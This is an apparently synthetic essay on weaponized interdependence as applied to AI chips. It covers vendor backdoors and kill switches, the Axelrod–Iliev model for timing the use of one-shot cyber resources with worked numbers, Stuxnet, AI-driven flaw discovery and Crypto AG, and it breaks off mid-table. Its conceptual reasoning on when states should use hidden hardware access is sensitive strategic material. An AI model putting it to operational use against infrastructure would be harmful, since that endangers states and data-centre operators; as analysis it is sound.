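# Weaponized interdependence and the single-use value of vendor backdoors in AI hardware

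## How control of a supplier becomes power over other states

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over central points in a global network to gather information on others or deny them access. The standard examples come from banking and the internet, but the idea also applies to AI chips, the specialized processors that companies link by the thousand in data centres to train and run artificial intelligence models. Few firms can make these chips, so states without such a firm buy them from abroad, sometimes from a rival.

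If a government could shut down a rival state's largest AI data centre with one command, through chips its own companies had sold there, the command might work only once. The rival's engineers would look for the cause. If they found it, they would close the same route in every other machine they own, and their government would start looking for another supplier. Nobody has publicly documented a state using hidden access to an AI data centre against its owner, so any estimate of what this power is worth to the state that holds it, and of whether it is worth more used, threatened or left alone, has to rely on analogies with other equipment and networks.

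### Why networks grow hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, supplied the theory that ties those cases together. It disputes a liberal view of globalization in which trade and communication make states depend on one another about equally, so that nobody gains much by coercion. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the best-known proponents of that view, granted that the United States looked like the centre of many networks. They expected the imbalance to shrink as new connections filled the gaps, while Farrell and Newman expected it to last.

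Their reason is the way networks grow. A network consists of nodes (a bank, an internet exchange, a factory) and the ties between them. Some nodes become hubs, which are firms or facilities that many others in the network depend on and cannot easily replace. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because a newcomer tends to connect to a node that already has many ties and so gives access to more of the network. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, and a firm at the centre sees more business and learns faster than one at the edge. An early lead therefore tends to widen. A challenger with a better product must then still persuade a great many users to move together, since anyone who moves alone loses their connection to the rest.

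European and American banks founded SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, in 1973 because they feared depending on a messaging system that a competitor, the future Citibank, was building. When SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year, and hardly any large bank could do without it.

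Ordinary dependence between two trading partners gives less power, because a country that buys too much from one neighbour can look for another supplier. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the European Union had been able to close only their own markets to Iran, Iran could have turned to other financial partners. It could not, because those partners also reached each other through SWIFT.

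### Watching and excluding

A hub lets a state see what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman took the name "panopticon" from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Both effects are older than computers. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's telegraph cables, shipping finance and insurance, which gave its planners an unusual view of where strategic goods were going and ideas about how to stop them. Germany responded by working on wireless communication.

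To hold these advantages, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's operators do what the state wants. A state may lack either one. In the case of SWIFT, the laws and agencies came late.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2026), *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell said that when the FBI tried a subpoena during this period, SWIFT called on friends in the US Treasury, where officials thought it their job to shield the financial system from the national security agencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury changed sides and served its own subpoenas,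 which SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia. SWIFT was already a hub before the attacks, but the Treasury had not been willing to use it as one.

The Treasury read those records in secret until *The New York Times* reported the programme in 2006. The exclusion of Iranian banks came later, in 2012. That February, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT if it kept serving them. In March the EU prohibited the service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could have done this alone, because the EU was too divided to act without American pressure and Washington would have struggled to coerce a European cooperative against united European opposition. Iran's negotiators later made relief from the ban a priority, and that relief formed a key part of the 2015 nuclear deal.

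The internet turned out differently, and the American position there was, if anything, stronger. Around 300 cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic, and a few American companies hold much of the world's correspondence and files. American agencies used this position for surveillance, which Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called "a home game for us". Under a programme called PRISM, the government compelled technology companies to produce records on foreigners. It also collected data in bulk from the telecommunications firms that run the internet's main lines, including the internal traffic of companies that had not agreed to this and did not know about it.

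Yet the United States did not shut other countries out of the internet. Successive administrations had promised to let online commerce regulate itself, and they believed that an open internet served American business and values. They also had no equivalent of the Treasury's sanctions office that could order a search engine or social network to stop serving a country. So although the government had jurisdiction over both hubs, it could use the financial one to exclude countries, with European help, but could use the internet only to watch them. For chips, the theory's most useful point is that where a company is based does not settle what its government can make it do.

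### Why use invites exit

Farrell and Newman acknowledge a limit to their argument, which is that states stay in a network only while leaving would hurt them more than staying. Using a hub as a weapon makes staying worse for the target and for any state that can imagine being next. In 2019 they already saw this in China, which was rethinking its reliance on foreign chips after an American ban on supplying the telecommunications firm ZTE. In the interview with Krugman, Farrell said the two had never regarded the situation as an equilibrium unless the state with the weapon was extremely careful.

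States also react to sanctions aimed at others. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Edward Fishman, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, traces China's cross-border payment system to the 2014 US sanctions on Russia. China launched the system in 2015, and about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. It remains much smaller than SWIFT, but Fishman thinks China wants a backup it could expand quickly in a crisis. If so, the system's current size is a poor measure of how much leverage the United States has lost.

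Even while the leverage lasts, it may not win concessions. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a volume of responses to the theory, Daniel Drezner argues that controlling a hub makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but no more likely to succeed. A state that can act alone and with little loss to itself will act more often, but whether the target gives way still depends on clear demands, allied support, and how much future conflict the two sides expect. Drezner points to the first Trump administration's financial sanctions, which won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela. He adds that many attempts have failed because the targets saw them coming and prepared.

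This is a serious objection, and the SWIFT case supports it more than Farrell and Newman's account might suggest. The United States and Europe both backed the exclusion of Iranian institutions in 2012, which contributed to a deal with Iran. In 2018 the United States left that deal and pressed SWIFT to drop Iranian institutions again, this time over European resistance. SWIFT complied, so the chokepoint still worked as a way to deny access. But Iran made no concession that Drezner could find two years later, and the German foreign minister began to talk of separate European payment channels. A chokepoint that reliably does damage may therefore be a poor way to obtain obedience.

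Farrell and Newman have since focused more on how other states react. In July 2025 they published *The Enshittification of American Power* in *Wired*. According to a summary by Longreads, the essay describes American allies who fear losing access to dollar payments, F-35 maintenance and Starlink, and who are exploring technological independence despite its cost. The 2019 article had raised the defection of allies only at the end, as a distant danger. Farrell (2026), *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, extends the worry to states in general. In an essay with Yeling Tan, he and Newman argue that governments have become fixated on their own leverage and have stopped asking what happens when everyone builds it up at once. They call the result a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself frightens the others into doing the same, and all end up less safe.

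### What a seller of chips can still reach

Fishman's test for a true chokepoint can help judge whether AI chips belong in this theory. One country or a close coalition must dominate the market, buyers must lack short-term substitutes, and the controlling side must be able to inflict much more harm than it suffers. Medical masks failed the test in 2020. The United States had imported about three-quarters of its supply from China, and shelves emptied when China held back exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A chokepoint therefore depends on replacement time, the time a buyer needs to substitute another supplier at useful scale.

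Chips do much better on dominance and replacement time. Fishman puts the American firm Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent. Further up the supply chain, only the Dutch company ASML can build the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Farrell links China's difficulty in catching up in AI to the American pressure that keeps those machines out of the country. Keeping the harm one-sided is harder, because China controls materials that Western industry needs.

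The SWIFT comparison tends to hide a further difficulty. Every payment instruction passes through a network that SWIFT keeps, so whoever commands SWIFT can read or refuse the next one. A chip sold to another country can work for years without sending anything back to its maker. The theory as Farrell and Newman stated it gives the United States power over the next chip a rival wants to buy, but power over the chips the rival already owns requires some connection that remains after the sale.

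Most modern equipment has such connections for routine reasons. Firmware is the software stored inside a device that starts it up and tells its parts how to work. Vendors update it to repair faults or close security holes, and devices commonly accept only updates that carry the vendor's digital signature. Operators with tens of thousands of machines also want remote management, which lets a technician watch a server, restart it or reinstall its software from somewhere else. Repairs and spare parts give the supplier further access. A vendor channel is any route by which a supplier can reach equipment it has sold. A careful buyer can narrow these channels by keeping a data centre off the public internet, testing updates before installing them and running its own management system, but refusing all help from the supplier is harder because faults would then stay unrepaired.

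A backdoor is a vendor channel hidden from the buyer. A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable the equipment. The two are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A backdoor built for spying may be unable to disable anything, and a seller can disclose a kill switch in the contract. A backdoor also doesn't imply that the company is guilty. A government may work through a firm's systems without telling the firm, as the tapping of internal company traffic showed.

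### Refusing, watching, disabling

With these terms in place, it is possible to separate three acts that the phrase "weaponizing chips" runs together.

Refusing future sales is the basic form of the chokepoint effect. The government announces the refusal publicly and has export-control law to support it, so it has no secret to lose. Chips already delivered keep running, and the buyer feels the loss gradually as its machines age and its competitors install newer ones.

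A state that spies through installed equipment extends the panopticon effect to the buyer's own premises. Because the spying breaks nothing, the buyer has no particular reason to investigate, and the channel can supply intelligence for years. It must stay secret throughout, and the risk of exposure comes when the state acts on what it has learned in a way that only a leak could explain.

Disabling installed equipment has no real counterpart in Farrell and Newman's two cases. Iran's banks lost an ongoing service from SWIFT, but nobody disabled their computers. Disabling an AI data centre would take effect immediately, and the owner would certainly notice, though they might at first suspect an ordinary fault. The institutional condition is also harder to meet, because a law that lets a government block future shipments does not, on its own, oblige a company to disable equipment it has already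 delivered.

When a seller stops servicing equipment, the equipment keeps working at first but gradually deteriorates, which is why American allies worry about the maintenance of fighter aircraft. This delay matters strategically because it gives the buyer time to find parts, engineers or another supplier, which a sudden failure during a crisis would not.

### Losing the channel and losing the customer

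A state that uses its control of a supplier risks exposure and decoupling. Exposure means the target discovers a channel and can then close it. Decoupling means a buyer moves away from a foreign supplier it no longer trusts or can no longer rely on. Either can happen without the other.

Banks kept using SWIFT after the press revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was reading its records. European politicians protested over civil liberties, while American cabinet members defended the programme. According to Farrell and Newman, it survived because the dominant coalition in the EU wanted a share of the intelligence. China, by contrast, started building an alternative payment system in response to public sanctions, which involved no hidden channel.

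Exposure and decoupling also differ in size and pace. Exposure can be quick, but it removes only the hidden access, and perhaps only part of that if engineers find one route and miss another. Decoupling removes the hub, and with it the revenue, the chance to monitor, and the power to refuse the next sale, but only as fast as the target can replace the equipment. A state that learns its data centres run on a rival's unsafe chips may have to keep most of them running because it has no replacements. A government deciding whether to use a backdoor therefore has to estimate separately how likely the target is to find it and how soon the target could do without the supplier. It must also allow for the chance that an unused backdoor will disappear while it waits, through a routine update or a change of equipment.

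### Three candidate answers

One possible answer to the opening question is that a backdoor is a weak deterrent. A threat can deter a rival only if the rival hears it before acting and believes it. A government that described its backdoor in enough detail to be believed would show the rival's engineers where to look, while saying nothing would leave the rival with no threat to consider. Drezner's observation that coercion is attempted more often than it works adds to the doubt.

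A backdoor may matter most as a latent threat, an unused capability, known or suspected, that changes what a rival does. Fishman argues, about economic weapons generally, that if Washington wants to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold the leverage in reserve, but if it wants to weaken China beforehand, it should cut off the technology now. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) argue that the United States and China can each do the other serious damage, that neither has used its capacity in full, and that this mutual vulnerability prevents further decoupling. However, their examples are semiconductors and rare earths, which both governments can see and count. A backdoor could have the same effect only on a rival that suspected it was there.

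The third answer is that the capability is self-defeating, because suspicion may also do its holder more harm than good. Buyers can react before there is proof or an attack. Drezner notes that networks built by private firms arouse less wariness than those built by states, such as Russia's gas pipelines. A chipmaker suspected of hiding a channel for its government would lose some of that advantage with every foreign customer, including friendly ones. A similar reaction has already begun in cloud computing, where four American companies hold over 70 percent of the world market. European governments are paying for "sovereign clouds" beyond the reach of American law and replacing American software in sensitive agencies, even though Fishman lists the cloud among the fields that Washington has not yet exploited.

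## When to use a weapon that may work only once

A government with a backdoor into a rival's data centres must repeatedly decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. Spies and generals faced this choice long before data centres existed.

### From double agents to software flaws

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, noticed that double agents, cracked codes and new weapons can all surprise an enemy, but each use may show the enemy how the surprise worked. In the Second World War, Britain's Ultra operation decoded German messages, and any success that only a broken code could explain put the operation at risk. Axelrod cites one author who believed that Britain let the Germans bomb Coventry to protect the secret, and two historians who disputed that claim.

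Axelrod illustrated the trade-off with a dice game in which waiting for a better roll costs money. On average, a player earns $7 by taking any roll and $8.25 by waiting for a three or higher, but loses $3 by holding out for a six. He showed that the best policy for problems of this type is always to set a minimum and act whenever the stakes reach it.

Axelrod and Iliev applied the same reasoning to computer attacks in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). They use "resource" to mean whatever lets an attacker exploit a weakness in a particular target's system, for spying or sabotage. A resource may be a software flaw nobody else knows about, a well-placed insider or a combination of such things. They do not discuss vendor backdoors, but these fit the definition.

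### The model

The model needs seven quantities, and a period is usually a year.

- *s* is the stakes, meaning how much it would be worth to use the resource now. The holder knows the current stakes and how likely each level is in future, but not when a given level will come up.
- *T* is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which using the resource is worth the risk of losing it. The holder chooses it.
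- *G(T)* is the average gain from a use under that threshold. If stakes run from 1 to 6 like a die and the holder acts only on a 5 or 6, *G* is 5.5.
- *S* is stealth, the probability that the resource is still usable next period if the holder uses it now.
- *P* is persistence, the probability that it is still usable next period if the holder does not use it now.
- *w* is the discount rate. At 0.9, a gain next year counts for nine-tenths of the same gain today.
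- *V* is the value of the resource to its holder.

The chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year is Pr(*s* ≥ *T*), or *q* for short. In such a year the holder collects *G(T)* and keeps the resource with probability *S*. In any other year the holder collects nothing and keeps it with probability *P*. A resource that survives is worth *V* again next year, discounted by *w*, because the holder then faces the same problem. This gives

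V = q(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Moving every term that contains *V* to the left produces

V(1 − qwS − (1 − q)wP) = qG(T)

The expression in the outer brackets is equal to (1 − wP) + qw(P − S). Dividing by it, and writing *q* out in full, gives Axelrod and Iliev's formula:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / ((1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S))

The best threshold is the value of *T* that maximizes *V*. The holder can also compare using the resource now, which brings *s* plus a later value of *wSV*, with waiting, which brings *wPV*. The holder should therefore act when *s* is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. The gap between persistence and stealth, *P* − *S*, is the extra risk of losing the resource by using it.

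### Why persistence and stealth pull apart

High persistence and high stealth both make a resource more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing. A holder can wait to use a persistent resource, because it will probably still work next year, but has less reason to save a stealthy one, because it will probably still work after being used.

Axelrod and Iliev show this in two tables, both with a discount rate of 0.9 and stakes equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. In the first, stealth is always half of persistence. When persistence is only 0.1, the best policy is to use the resource at any stakes, which makes it worth 3.66. Waiting for stakes of 6 would reduce its value to 1.09. The holder should wait for stakes of at least 3 when persistence is 0.8, and at least 4 when it is 1.0.

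The second table fixes persistence at 0.8 and varies stealth. At a stealth of 0.1, the best threshold is 3 and the resource is worth 4.29. At 0.5, the threshold drops to 2. At 0.8, stealth equals persistence, so using the resource adds no risk. The holder should then act at every opportunity, and the resource is worth 12.50.

The best time to use the weapon also depends on how much the stakes vary. A criminal with stolen card numbers gains about as much in one month as in the next, and should use them as soon and for as long as possible. For states, the most important events in international politics matter far more than ordinary ones. The more unequal the stakes are, the higher the best threshold for using the weapon, and the longer a state will probably wait.

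For AI hardware, this suggests that a state with access to a rival's machines would routinely use that access to spy, but rarely, if ever, to disable them. It also means that the absence of any publicly known attack through a backdoor on an AI data centre is weak evidence of safety, because one would expect it whether no such backdoor existed or a patient government held one. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate.

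### One backdoor, one use

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can shut down a rival's AI data centre through a backdoor, but the rival is certain to find and close it afterwards, so *S* = 0. The discount rate is 0.9. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, where 1 might be a minor diplomatic quarrel and 32 a war.

Suppose first that an unused backdoor has a 95 percent chance of lasting another year. Then wP is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and 1 − wP is 0.145. If the government acts at stakes of 16 or more, it acts in two years out of six and gains 24 on average when it does, so the top of the formula is 24 × 1/3 = 8. The bottom is 0.145 + 0.855 × 1/3 = 0.43. The backdoor is worth 8 / 0.43, or about 18.6.

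If the government waits for 32, the top becomes 32 × 1/6 = 5.33 and the bottom 0.145 + 0.855 × 1/6 = 0.2875, which gives 18.55. The threshold of 16 wins, but barely. The same arithmetic for each threshold, and for two changes to the assumptions, gives these values:

| Act at stakes of at least | Chance in a year | Average stakes when used | Value, P = 0.95 | Value, P = 0.5 | Value, P = 0.95 and each use costs 6 |
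|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 10.5 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 12.4 | 12.05 | 11.17 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 15.0 | 13.99 | 11.76 | 8.39 |
| 8 | 3/6 | 18.7 | 16.30 | **12.04** | 11.06 |
| 16 | 2/6 | 24.0 | **18.60** | 11.43 | 13.95 |
| 32 | 1/6 | 32.0 | 18.55 | 8.53 | **15.07** |

In the column for P = 0.5, the rival has become suspicious and started inspecting its equipment, and the backdoor has only an even chance of lasting another year. The best threshold falls to 8. The numerator of the formula is then 18.67 × 1/2 = 9.33 and the denominator is 0.55 + 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.775, so the backdoor is worth about 12.0. A government that kept waiting for 32 would have only a 29 percent chance of ever using it. Suspicion reduces the backdoor's value to the holder by a third and makes an attack over a middling dispute worthwhile. A rival that shows its suspicions without finding the backdoor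 may therefore prompt an earlier attack.

In the last column, P is again 0.95, but the government loses 6 in trade and trust each time it uses the weapon, whatever the dispute is about. Waiting for 32 now brings a net gain of 26, so the top of the formula is 26 × 1/6 = 4.33, and the value is 4.33 / 0.2875, or about 15.1. Acting at 16 as well is worth less, because a net gain of 10 no longer justifies giving up the chance of 26 later. The loss makes the government more patient but reduces the value by less than a fifth, because a government that waits for the largest prize loses 6 only when it gains 32.

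Suspicion and cost move the threshold in opposite directions. With both present (P = 0.5 and a cost of 6), the best threshold is 16, as it was at the start, but the backdoor is worth only about 8.6. An outsider would see the same restraint in both cases, so could not tell from it how much the backdoor was worth.

### What Stuxnet cost Iran

The best-documented attack that Axelrod and Iliev examine is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made some of the centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, run at damaging speeds while the control panel showed nothing wrong. Analysts generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally accepted responsibility.

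Stuxnet depended on four software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence was low, because any of these flaws might have been discovered at any time. Its stealth was comparatively good, since it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because a delay to Iran's programme was worth most before Iran could make enough enriched uranium for a weapon. All three conditions favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

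One estimate is that Stuxnet damaged 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and set Iran back about six months, although Iran seems to have made the repairs within two. The International Atomic Energy Agency's quarterly inspection reports, which Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) studied in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest a smaller effect. They also found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, but that was roughly one in nine of the peak of 8,692 installed, and up to a tenth could fail in a normal year anyway. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the breakage, but not a proven one.

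Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. It stayed well below the centrifuges' designed output, and Iran later needed more raw material to produce the same amount, so the worm may have done some hidden damage. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) describes an update from the same institute, which concluded that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute, that stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

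Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes further, arguing that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and may have helped Iran. Part of her reasoning, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, is that Iran protected its facilities more carefully afterwards, which made the next attack harder. Meanwhile, other countries believed that the programme had suffered a major setback and let it progress quietly. Nobody can observe how fast the programme would have expanded without Stuxnet, so a net benefit to Iran is hard to establish, but the evidence for a six-month setback is also weak.

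The small effect may have been partly deliberate. Albright and his co-authors point out that Stuxnet failed if the aim was to destroy every centrifuge at Natanz, but may have succeeded for a time if the aim was to break a limited number without revealing the cause. The formula treats *G* and *S* as separate inputs, but Stuxnet's builders seem to have given up some of one for more of the other, accepting less damage so that the weapon would last longer. Someone who wanted to stop an AI data centre during a crisis would have to do the opposite, because the shutdown would have to be noticed to be useful, which is why the worked example sets stealth to zero.

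The presumed attackers behind Stuxnet also had less to lose than a country using a vendor backdoor would. They exploited flaws in equipment that Iran had obtained from other countries, much of it by smuggling, and they had very little trade with Iran to protect. A country whose own companies sell the chips could lose customers all over the world, so it would have reason to wait for higher stakes than the builders of Stuxnet did.

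### Can anyone measure these quantities?

Stuxnet fits the model, but almost any attack would, because Axelrod and Iliev can explain early use by low persistence, high stealth or high stakes, and they estimate all three after the event. Iran's hurried attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the cleanup took only four days. They explain it by the stakes alone, because Iran presumably felt it had to show that it was not passive. For everyday Chinese cyber espionage they suggest low persistence or high stealth. China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 is the only case they cannot fit to the model, and they conclude that China acted too early. Eerke Boiten, on a University of Kent blog, observed that Axelrod and Iliev never assign values to the variables or use the formula in their case studies. He still thought the concepts useful for discussing what raises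 or lowers each quantity.

Paulson and Griffin make a more detailed objection in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They accept that history offers enough information to estimate *S* and *P*, but argue that the stakes are defined too vaguely to be useful, especially as politicians in a polarized country tend to treat every situation as high-stakes. They call a threshold expressed in such units "immeasurable". They add that the model does not explicitly account for losses, such as the diplomatic harm after Germany learned that the United States had allegedly tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

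The objection about stakes is correct, and it matters more for AI than for most targets. Officials would have to compare the value of stopping a rival's data centre during a trade dispute with its value during a war, or in a year when the rival seemed close to a decisive advance in AI, and they have no experience of any of these. Persistence is less of a problem. In the worked example without the cost of 6, the best threshold is 16 for any *P* between about 0.67 and 0.95, so a rough guess would do. Near the upper end, a tiny change in *P* can move the best threshold to 32, but the two policies are worth almost the same there.

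Paulson and Griffin propose a model without stakes or thresholds, in which the holder chooses the date of use that gives the highest total of gains and losses, both of which can change over time. The weapon brings its first gain only if it survives until that date. In each later year it brings a further gain if the target has not found it and a loss if the target has. Paulson and Griffin prove that when gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the holder should use the weapon either immediately or never. This agrees with Axelrod and Iliev's advice for constant stakes, since there is no reason to wait if no better occasion can come.

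With a discount rate of 0.9, a loss that starts next year and never ends adds up to nine times its annual amount (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). Under the paper's rule, the holder of a backdoor that works once should use it only if the immediate gain exceeds that total. The one-time loss of 6 in the example is therefore equivalent to losing two-thirds of a unit every year from then on. If foreign buyers remember the backdoor's use for years, even a small annual loss of sales could outweigh a large immediate gain.

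They also test gains that rise or fall at random each period. For Stuxnet, they assume a persistence of 0.2, a stealth of 0.8, an initial gain of 5 and a loss of 2. When the gain moves by 1 each period, immediate use is always best, which matches Axelrod and Iliev's conclusion. When it moves by 5, immediate use is best in only about 35 percent of the simulations.

These results deserve some caution because Paulson and Griffin pick the best date for each simulation after seeing the whole path of gains, which no government can do. Their formula also makes only the first gain depend on the weapon surviving until launch, and counts the later gains and losses whether or not it survives. Their model improves on the earlier one by counting losses, but it is a worse guide to how long to wait, because officials can apply the earlier model's threshold using the information they have on the day.

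### What the model leaves out

Both models treat persistence as a fixed number, although a buyer who thinks ahead can lower it. Buyers are most likely to take precautions when they expect trouble, so a backdoor may be least reliable when the stakes are highest. Suppose, in the first version of the worked example, that the rival isolates its data centres in a serious crisis, so the backdoor works only half the time at stakes of 32. An attempt at those stakes would be worth 16 on average, and the value of the backdoor would fall from 18.6 to 12.4, about as large a loss as the one from lasting suspicion.

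The stakes are also set outside the model. Axelrod assumed in 1979 that they do not depend on whether the holder uses the resource, and he and Iliev kept this assumption while granting that it may fail over short periods. It would probably fail in a confrontation between two nuclear powers. Shutting down a rival's most important data centre could raise the stakes from 8 to 32, when the government could no longer use the backdoor. If the government had cut off chip sales the year before, its rival would also have fewer good machines left to disable. Axelrod and Iliev call for a version of the model in which both sides can attack and learn from each other.

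Finally, in the model, an unused backdoor has value only because its holder may use it later. *V* therefore excludes both the benefit of deterring rivals and the reputational harm of driving away customers who fear the backdoor.

### Faster flaw-finding and the pressure to act

When Axelrod and Iliev wrote, secret flaws tended to stay secret. They cite evidence that, over three years, other people independently found only about 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. That implies an annual persistence of 0.98 or more. At that level, the government in the worked example should wait for stakes of 32. They expected that if more people searched for flaws, someone else would be more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the target. Persistence would then fall, lowering both the threshold and the price of each flaw.

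AI has since made flaws much easier to find. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that AI had found first. Researchers using AI had started from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and turned it into working attacks in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Any intelligence agency that had been saving those flaws for a crisis began to lose them the day the patches came out, as websites gradually installed the fixes.

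Persistence depends on how often different people find the same flaw, and such repeat discoveries have clearly become more common. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, wrote that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by the spring of 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and every day, different people were reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. The kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day when they use AI.

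A rival's suspicion has also become more dangerous to the holder. In the worked example, a fall in persistence from 0.95 to 0.5 represented a rival growing suspicious. Finding the flaw once took such a rival months of work by scarce specialists, but a rumour and a large supply of AI agents may now be enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents worked out how to exploit a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires the United States to change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations.

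If AI makes dormant flaws easier to find, a backdoor that works once is worth less, and its holder has reason to use it sooner and for lower stakes. The effect on spying is less certain, because AI can also help a target notice an intruder, which lowers stealth and raises the threshold, meaning the stakes at which use is worthwhile. In Axelrod and Iliev's first table, where stealth and persistence shrink in proportion, the threshold still falls. If AI proved much better at catching intruders than at finding dormant flaws, the threshold would rise.

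It isn't clear how far any of this applies to AI hardware. Anyone can read the source code of PHP and Linux, but chipmakers keep much of their firmware private, and circuits are harder to inspect than programs. Some vendor channels also contain no flaw to find. If a buyer's machines accept any update signed by the supplier, a government that can compel the supplier to send a harmful update doesn't need to hide anything in the equipment beforehand, and AI could search the machines for years without finding anything wrong. Such a channel lasts as long as the buyer keeps accepting the supplier's updates, which depends on how much the buyer trusts the supplier and how long the equipment would take to replace.

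## Crypto AG and the Hezbollah pagers

Two secret operations show that a buyer's trust in a supplier can long outlast good reasons to doubt it, and that it can end abruptly. For almost half a century, American intelligence owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to foreign governments, and read the messages those governments thought they had protected. Israel used up its own secret supply channel over two days in September 2024, when it blew up thousands of pagers and radios that Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group and political party in Lebanon, had bought without knowing who was really selling them.

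### Who owned Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune selling the US Army a portable cipher machine in the Second World War. American codebreakers feared that his newer machines would stop them from reading other countries' messages, and in 1951 he informally agreed to sell the best models only to countries that Washington approved. He opened Crypto AG in Switzerland the next year. The CIA formalized the agreement in a paid contract in 1960. In June 1970, the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in equal shares for about $5.75 million. The BND gave up its half in 1993 and 1994, and the CIA remained the sole owner until it sold off the company's assets in 2018.

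The public learned most of this from Miller (2020), *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, a *Washington Post* investigation that the Daily Herald also ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. It draws on a classified 2004 CIA history and an oral history that BND officials compiled in 2008. American and German officials did not dispute the documents' authenticity, but both documents come from the services that ran the operation and describe it as a triumph.

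Miller puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* gives over sixty. The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American juntas and the Vatican. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists, Crypto AG was the preferred supplier to 80 to 90 percent of the world market for cipher equipment. That made it a hub, although few of its customers would have seen it as one. It made secure products for friendly governments and weakened versions for everybody else. Its two owners argued for years about which governments counted as friendly, because the Americans wanted to sell weakened machines to NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey.

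Customers transmitted their enciphered messages by radio or cable, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, intercepted them on the way. It could read them because it had helped to weaken the ciphers. The machines sent nothing back to their maker, and nobody had to access them after the sale, so calling this a backdoor stretches the definition slightly. But the buyer was in the same position as with any other backdoor, dependent on a supplier who had hidden something from it.

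In 1977, the NSA could read about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted. Crypto Museum reports an estimate that the share would have been 29 percent or less without Crypto AG. During the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, President Carter often asked how the Iranian leadership was reacting to the latest proposals. Bobby Ray Inman, who then ran the NSA, told Miller that the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time, because Iran and the Algerian intermediaries both used Crypto machines. During Iran's war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent through the machines and could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's communications.

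The Soviet Union and China, the governments whose messages Washington most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto AG because they correctly suspected its Western ties. Through the company's machines, Washington could learn about them only indirectly, by reading what other countries wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing.

### Fifty years of suspicion

Customers noticed problems early and kept noticing them. The table gives the better-documented cases, taken from Miller and Crypto Museum.

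| Buyer | Reason for suspicion | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Found a weakness in 1976 | Took modified machines that the NSA could still read; cancelled or suspended contracts in the 1990s |
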